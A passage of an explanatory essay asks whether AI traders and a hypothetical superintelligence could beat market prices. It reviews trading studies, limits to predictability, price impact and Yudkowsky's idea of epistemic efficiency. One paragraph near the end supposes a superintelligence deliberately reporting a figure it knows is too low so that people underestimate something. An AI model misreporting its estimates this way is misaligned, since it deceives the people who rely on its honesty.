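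Barton and colleagues compared the AI traders with 1,961 human traders on the same exchange. In the four days to 15 August, the AI traders made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for the humans. Over the week, 15% of the active AI accounts were in profit, compared with 53% of the human ones. The humans came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, and one week is short. But the AI traders' losses over the whole summer are consistent with these results.

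Like the finance students in Elm Wealth's experiment, the AI traders took too much risk on the wrong positions. They typically bet five times the money they put up for a position, regardless of how volatile the asset's price had been. The exchange forcibly closed only 205 of 6,400 positions because their losses had grown too large, but these accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades.

The traders' purchases also depended on details unrelated to value. The platform displayed the three assets that had risen most, and the traders chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't displayed. Users' settings largely determined the size of the bets. The results therefore apply to the whole system of model, settings and display. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 of the situations with several leading models, they couldn't tell the models apart by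 the quality of their decisions, which suggests that a better model in the same system would not have prevented the losses.

### A paper account that beat the index without its language model

Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report a much better return. They designed their system around two language-model analysts, one for company news and one for the economy, and it traded imaginary money through a real broker. The account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%.

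However, the account never used them. The software had fixed rules, called deterministic fallbacks, for when a language model gave no usable answer, and the account ran only on these rules throughout these months. It bought the ten or so shares that had risen most over the previous one to three months. The gain is therefore evidence about a simple momentum strategy in a rising market, not about whether a language model can predict prices.

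The strategy was also much riskier than the index. At its worst, the account fell 26.8% from its previous peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund. Borrowing to hold about 2.4 times as much of the fund would have earned roughly the same 34.5%, with a largest fall of about 15%, ignoring interest. The account therefore had a lower Sharpe ratio than the fund. A single record of less than six months also can't show much about the strategy's average return.

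In a separate test, Jia and colleagues replayed the same months with and without the language models' advice. All versions gained between 55.5% and 58.7%, so the advice made little difference. In one version, a model decided how much cash to hold. It chose 5% on nearly every date, and a rule that always held 5% did about as well. The replay was unreliable, however. Over the same dates, it earned 25.8 percentage points more than the real paper-trading account, a bigger gap than the account's lead over the index.

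### Forecasts compared with prediction-market prices

Prediction markets allow a more direct comparison, because both the price and the AI forecast are probabilities. Suppose a one-dollar contract trades at 60 cents and an AI system puts the chance of the event at 70%. If such events happen 70% of the time, a buyer gains 10 cents per contract on average, before fees. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In these cases, the price's score would be worse than the system's by 0.1², or 0.01.

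Comparing an AI system's forecasts with market prices depends on whether the system has been given the price. A system that copies the price will be exactly as accurate as the market but will never find a profitable bet. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and tests some models both with and without the market's forecast. Prophet Arena, which uses live contracts from the exchange Kalshi, gives models prices and news and measures both their accuracy and their betting returns.

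The two measures can give different results. Suppose the market price typically misses an event's true chance by 10 percentage points, and an AI system that hasn't seen the price typically misses by 15, with unrelated errors. If the price is 60 cents and the system's forecast is 70%, the best estimate combining them is about 63%, so the contract is worth buying if fees are below 3 cents. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can therefore show where a price is wrong, as long as it makes different mistakes. Conversely, a system might be more accurate than the market on average only because it does better on contracts that hardly anyone trades, where any sizable bet would move the price.

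In September 2026, an AI system won one of the seasonal cups on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the first time. Entrants compete on accuracy and don't bet against each other at a price. The win is evidence that an AI system can forecast better than the people who entered. Testing whether it could beat a market would require recording its forecasts alongside the prices available at the same moments and subtracting trading costs. A single cup also has so few questions that luck could affect the result.

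### Why the best systems may be missing

When deHaan presented the AI analyst to colleagues at Stanford, one asked why he didn't start a hedge fund. Berk's point that traders keep profitable methods secret also applies to AI systems, so public research probably leaves out the systems that work best.

Published results are also biased toward success, because a company selling a trading system wants to show a high return, and a researcher who has tried twelve versions may report only the one that did well. A published success may therefore be due to luck or look-ahead bias. Published failures are also limited evidence, because they cover only systems that nobody had a reason to hide.

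Data on real funds can also miss those that keep their use of AI secret. Chen, Sialm and Xu could identify an AI fund only if its strategy description mentioned the technique, and a secretive firm doesn't have to mention it. The funds they found managed about $12 billion in 2024, not much more than the Medallion fund alone held in 2018.

The models that Wang and Barton tested are also available to everyone. If a model that anybody can use for a few dollars could identify which of the largest American companies' stocks would outperform, traders would use it until prices reflected its advice. We would expect its failure to beat those prices whether or not a private system with better data or more computing power can still beat them.

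## Whether a superintelligence would outperform today's markets

None of the language models in Wang's trials had a reliable edge over the prices of large American shares, but a superintelligence would be far more capable than any of them. Yudkowsky argues that the efficient market hypothesis doesn't imply it would fail too, because efficiency is relative to an observer. A market can be efficient relative to every fund manager alive and still be inefficient relative to a superintelligence. The evidence for efficiency comes from people and programs that tried to predict prices and couldn't. Their failure doesn't show whether a superintelligence would also fail, just as a village's failure to beat its local chess champion doesn't show whether a grandmaster could.

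This reply removes the objection, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would succeed. Suppose a share will be worth 100 if a coin lands heads tomorrow and 0 if it lands tails, and it trades at 50. Nobody can predict the toss a day ahead, so the price is efficient relative to everyone, however intelligent. To beat the market by a useful amount, a superintelligence would need four things to be true:

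- The data it can obtain contain information about future prices that today's prices don't reflect.
- It can extract that information.
- It can trade before prices adjust.
- It has no rivals of equal ability.

The Medallion fund apparently met all four conditions for decades, though only with about $10 billion. All four can therefore be met at once, but it is unclear how much more a superintelligence could gain.

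### How much predictability is left

The most direct evidence on the first two conditions comes from *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025), which measures predictability by R², the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains. The best machine-learning models explain 1% to 2% of the monthly variation in American stock market returns when tested on new data. The paper estimates that at least 20% is predictable in principle.

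They could estimate this without finding the missing pattern. A model with many variables and few months of data mistakes some of the noise for a pattern, which makes its forecasts worse than always predicting zero. Chen and colleagues showed how to calculate the minimum size of this effect from the variables alone. Suppose the calculation shows that a model fitted to pure noise would have a squared error 25% larger than the error from always predicting zero. If the real model does exactly as well as predicting zero, it must have found something in the data that made up for the damage. In general, if L is the extra error and R² is the model's result on new data,

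true R² ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L).

In this example, the true R² is at least 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed, and we ignore the market's average rise, a forecaster with an R² of 20% predicts the direction correctly about 65% of the time. With an R² of 1% to 2%, the forecaster is right 53% to 55% of the time.

There are reasons to doubt the estimate. The calculation assumes the unpredictable part of each month's return has the same spread in every month, but calm and turbulent months come in clusters. Some of the predictable variation might also be a normal reward for risk that changes over time. Two of the three researchers also have ties to AQR, an investment firm where Bryan Kelly works and Semyon Malamud is a consultant.

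Even if the 20% is right, a superintelligence might not be able to use it. The pattern is hard to find because there are too few months of stock market history, and more intelligence wouldn't add any. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a great many variables each have a small, random effect. In that case, a standard method called ridge regression is already the best possible, so no system could learn more from the same data. In other cases a better method did help. They calculated that at least 10% of the variation in the Treasury bill rate was predictable after allowing for its previous value, and their best nonlinear model predicted 10%.

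Another obstacle is the time it takes to confirm that a strategy works. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) explains that the number of years needed is inversely proportional to the square of the strategy's Sharpe ratio. At a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the average gain takes about 25 years to reach twice its standard error. At 0.2, it takes about 100 years, and by then the pattern may have disappeared. A superintelligence could need fewer years of data if it had other reasons to trust a pattern, such as a good understanding of how the companies work.

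Ability seems to matter even when everyone has the same data. Professional traders in Elm Wealth's experiment made far more from the same front pages than students did. Today's AI systems may sometimes have an advantage too. According to *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), the 20 shares that an AI agent rated highest returned about 50% between April 2025 and January 2026, compared with 26% for an index of large American companies, although nine months is a short record.

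### What no forecaster could know

No method of analysis can extract more information about a future return than the data contain. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) applies a standard bound from information theory to this problem. If returns and data are jointly normal, and I is the mutual information between them in bits, the bound implies that

R² ≤ 1 − 2^(−2I).

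To reach an R² of 20%, a forecaster therefore needs data that carry about 0.16 bits of information about the next return. A forecaster with only 0.01 bits can't get above about 1.4%, however intelligent it is. Real returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the exact ceiling differs, but there is always a ceiling, and a superintelligence could raise it only by obtaining more data.

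Chaos makes prediction harder because small measurement errors grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper. Someone who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine more.

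Weather is also chaotic, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. The price of wheat in January depends partly on whether it will rain in July, which no superintelligence could work out by then. It might still estimate the odds of a dry July better than the market does, which would be enough to profit over many such bets, because a trader only has to be right on average. But Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the odds also change unpredictably, so even this advantage has limits.

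*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) says that markets may be chaotic in places but are more usefully thought of as "anti-inductive". People look for patterns and trade on them, which makes past patterns less likely to continue. The page also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. Their evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. It suggests that chief executives score lower because they also need skills such as charisma, which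 may come at the expense of intelligence.

A superintelligence would also lack some private facts. Suppose the drug company's published data, interpreted as well as possible, imply a 70% chance of success. A superintelligence with no access to the laboratory would buy the share at 50. If the trial has failed, the technician, who knows this, would gladly sell to it. The superintelligence would lose money on trades like this, but it could still profit across many such companies as long as sellers with her knowledge were rare.

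No trading program can guarantee a profit in every possible market. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves this by showing how to construct, for any given program, a series of prices that defeats it. At each step, he runs the program to find its next trade. If it buys, he lowers the price by 10%, and if it sells short, he raises the price by 10%. For a program that buys one share and then sells one short, the prices would be 100, 90 and 99, and the program would lose 10 and then 9. More computing time doesn't help the program, because Svozil can run it for just as long.

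He also proves the converse. If a computer program generates the prices, and they change at every step, a trader who has that program can profit at every step. Success therefore depends on what each side knows about the other. The people who set real prices don't have a superintelligence's code, so the first result rules out a guaranteed profit but not a profit on average. That result would matter more if rivals obtained a copy of the system and could predict its orders.

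All these limits apply to people too. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that limits to prediction don't imply that humans are close to them. AI Impacts compares three games: most people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, computers play chess far better than any person, and nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead in pinball. Predicting prices is probably like chess in some respects and pinball in others. The Medallion fund's record suggests that ordinary investors had not reached the limit of how well prices can be predicted.

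A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* made a different objection, that an agent needs long-range forecasts less when it can control what happens. For example, a superintelligence could buy shares in a struggling company and then design a better product for it. The old price would have been inefficient relative to the superintelligence, because the superintelligence's plans were private information. But it would have profited by improving the company, not by understanding it better than other investors did.

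### The cost of trading on a large scale

Some predictions are worthless unless the trader acts almost immediately. In the races to trade first on the London Stock Exchange, an AI system that took one second to choose a trade would be about 100,000 times too slow. It could write a simpler program to trade on its behalf, but that program would compete with firms that already have very fast equipment. A superintelligence would have a larger advantage in predictions that take a lot of thought and stay useful for days or weeks.

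It would then have to buy without moving the price too far. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, studied orders from every trading account in all the heavily traded shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 2012 and 2019. They found that price impact grows with the square root of the amount traded. If Q is the size of the purchase, V is the amount of the share that normally trades in a day, and σ is the typical size of a daily price move, the average impact is

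c × σ × √(Q / V),

where c averaged 0.842 across the shares. For a share that typically moves 2% a day, buying a tenth of a day's trading raises the price by about 0.53%. Buying four times as much doubles the impact.

Suppose a superintelligence knows that such a share is 0.5% too cheap, and that $1 billion of it changes hands each day. It makes the most money by buying until its own orders have raised the price by 0.5%, which takes about $88 million. The average price it pays includes two-thirds of that rise, so it gains about 0.17%, or $147,000. If the share were 1% too cheap, it could buy about $353 million and gain about $1.2 million. Much better forecasts would therefore be worth far more, because doubling the pricing error multiplies the profit by eight. But the superintelligence would still need to find about 850 errors of 1% in shares like this one to make $1 billion, before the cost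 of selling the shares afterwards.

Cleverer trading probably wouldn't avoid this cost. Sato and Kanazawa measured the relationship separately for 1,293 active traders with many different strategies, and every trader's results were consistent with the square-root law. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that the law also holds for the small orders that make up a large trade, and interprets this as evidence that price impact is mechanical. If so, orders move the price even when other traders don't suspect the buyer knows anything, and a superintelligence couldn't avoid the impact by hiding its identity.

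However, the Tokyo results come from one country and from traders of ordinary human ability. A superintelligence might be better at choosing when to trade, or at finding sellers who have large amounts to sell. It could also spread its money across thousands of assets. Price impact limits how much it could earn from each error, but its total earnings also depend on how many errors it could find, which is unknown.

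### The first superintelligence and a market full of them

The first superintelligence to trade would resemble Kyle's insider, who has no rivals and can buy slowly. Holden and Subrahmanyam's *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (1992) extends Kyle's model to several traders who know the same thing. Each hurries to profit before the others do, so most of their shared information reaches the price very quickly. As the time between rounds of trading shrinks towards zero, their trades reveal all of it immediately. Their *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* (1994) shows that even a single informed trader uses up her advantage quickly if she dislikes risk. The first superintelligence would therefore have more time to profit if it didn't mind large swings in its wealth.

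A superintelligence would also have to find people willing to trade with it. Milgrom and Stokey's argument implies that someone who knows the buyer is a superintelligence should ask why it wants to buy, and may refuse to sell. The superintelligence would do best while other traders couldn't recognise its orders, or while enough of them had to sell for reasons of their own. If it kept winning, some traders would leave the market and others would charge more to trade.

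In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) studied what happens as capable AI traders become common. In his model, all investors have the same public record and each has a private clue, but some have systems that can extract more from the public record. He trained neural networks on data from simulated markets, let them trade, and measured how much an investor would gain by upgrading from a weak system to a strong one. The gain was 44% smaller when strong systems were widespread than when they were rare.

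The gain shrinks because prices already contain much of what strong systems have worked out. An investor with a weak system can therefore learn more from the price. In the same experiment, as strong systems spread, seeing the price became 12.4% more useful to an observer with limited computing power and 6.8% less useful to an observer with advanced tools. The market became more efficient with respect to public data, and people who couldn't analyse those data got part of the benefit.

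Shimao found that prices can reveal less private news at the same time. Suppose an investor visits a supplier and learns that a company's orders are strong. If her AI system has already inferred good sales from public reports, the visit changes her forecast only slightly. She trades less on what she saw, so less of it reaches the price. In one of his calculations, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell by about 16% after advanced systems arrived and investors retrained their own systems on the new prices.

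He also found a related pattern in real data. He used a simple model and a richer one to predict the quarterly earnings of American companies, then gave both models each company's current share price, market value and latest monthly return. Across 58,807 forecasts, the market data reduced the simple model's error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%. Both reductions are small, but the weaker model improved more.

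Shimao's neural networks were far from superintelligent, so we can't use the 44% to predict what would happen in a market full of superintelligences. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Some gain remained in his experiment, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument would suggest if computing is expensive.

Yudkowsky's argument is about today's markets, so it applies most clearly to the first superintelligence to enter them. Once many superintelligences are trading, prices could be efficient relative to each of them, much as today's prices are efficient relative to most fund managers. A newly built superintelligence would then have no reason to expect large profits from public data.

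### Treating a superintelligence's estimates like prices

Most people accept that they can't tell whether a large company's shares are priced too high or too low. Yudkowsky thinks they should also accept that they can't tell whether a superintelligence's estimates are too high or too low.

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, from the mathematics and AI safety website Arbital, calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun won't get the number exactly right, but you shouldn't expect it to guess 10% too low because it forgot how light hydrogen atoms are. If you can think of that mistake, so can the superintelligence, and it will already have corrected for it.

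An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own goals, as the best strategy you can think of. In the standard example, a strong chess program makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, who should assume that he has missed something. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that this takes a large gap in skill. An opponent who is only somewhat better than you will usually win, but you will sometimes correctly spot a blunder. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is instrumentally efficient relative to most people but not relative to the chess program Stockfish.

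Liquid markets illustrate only epistemic efficiency, because prices are estimates and don't supply plans. Arbital gives the example of designing a new kind of nuclear reactor. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market that would produce a design at least as good as any a person could suggest. Traders can bet on which of several designs would work best, but only after somebody has thought of the designs.

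Companies can make obvious mistakes even when their shares are priced well. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long thought was wrong. The earlier price may have been a good estimate of the company's value with the mistake uncorrected. Investors who saw the mistake usually couldn't make the company correct it, so they couldn't profit from knowing about it.

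The comparison between prices and a superintelligence's estimates also has limits. People trust liquid prices because anyone who finds an error can make money by correcting it. Nobody corrects a superintelligence's estimates by trading against them, so people would have to rely on its ability and honesty. If it wanted people to underestimate something, it could report a figure it knew was too low, and someone who understood its aims could predict the direction of the error. The definition therefore applies to the system's beliefs, which may differ from what it tells people.

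### Christiano's objection

Arbital's page uses these definitions to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. In a comment on the page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that very little depends on the threshold the definitions set. A system that is epistemically efficient relative to people is roughly one that is better than people in every way, while most discussions of powerful AI concern systems that are better in some ways. He saw no sudden change in the safety problem, or in the economic value of AI, when a system overtakes people at the last remaining task. He thought the threshold mattered mainly for how hard it would be for humans to do anything useful.

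Yudkowsky replied that a system with enough cognitive power would plausibly be efficient. Assuming efficiency also gives a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will make a mistake they can see. If they can see a better way for the system to reach its goals, it should be able to see one too. But he conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

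Two trading examples support Christiano's point. Medallion reportedly made its fortune by being right on 50.75% of its trades, and the technician needs only one fact to profit. Neither is better than the market in every way. Similarly, an AI system could make large profits even if people could predict many of its errors, as long as it knew which of its forecasts were reliable and bet only on those. Full efficiency matters when someone claims to have found a particular mistake in the system's estimate, the situation Yudkowsky's reply addresses.

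### A proof that leaves out private information

Another commenter on the Arbital page offered a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. It has two assumptions:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. Predicting the remaining errors in its own predictions is a task at which a superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans.

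Suppose a person could predict an error in one of the superintelligence's estimates. The superintelligence could then predict the error too, by the second assumption, and would already have corrected it, by the first. This is a contradiction, so nobody can predict which way the superintelligence will be wrong.

The technician in the drug company is a counterexample. The superintelligence reasons perfectly from the published data, puts the trial's chance of success at 70%, and so values the share at 70. The technician has only ordinary abilities, but she has seen that the trial failed, so she knows this estimate is 70 too high. The superintelligence can't predict the error, because nothing in its data reveals the result.

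The second assumption fails here because prediction depends on information as well as ability. The superintelligence may be better at predicting errors whenever both sides have the same information, but the technician has information that it lacks. As with martingales, if an estimate is the best possible given everything the superintelligence knows, nobody who knows only part of that can predict the direction of its error, but someone who knows something else may be able to.

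A second gap remains even when the information is the same. The first assumption is that the superintelligence corrects the biases it knows about, but it may not have discovered every bias it could. If it spends a thousandth of a second on an estimate and a specialist spends a year on the same question, the specialist might find an error that the superintelligence could easily have found if it had considered the question worth more time.

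The proof requires two conditions. The person must have no relevant information that the superintelligence lacks, and the superintelligence must have thought about the question enough to find any error the person could find. The hydrogen example meets both, unless somebody has a secret measurement of the Sun. Trading often does not meet the first, because company directors, laboratory staff and government officials learn things before anyone else does. Even in a market full of superintelligences, the technician could sell her shares at 70 the day before they became worthless.
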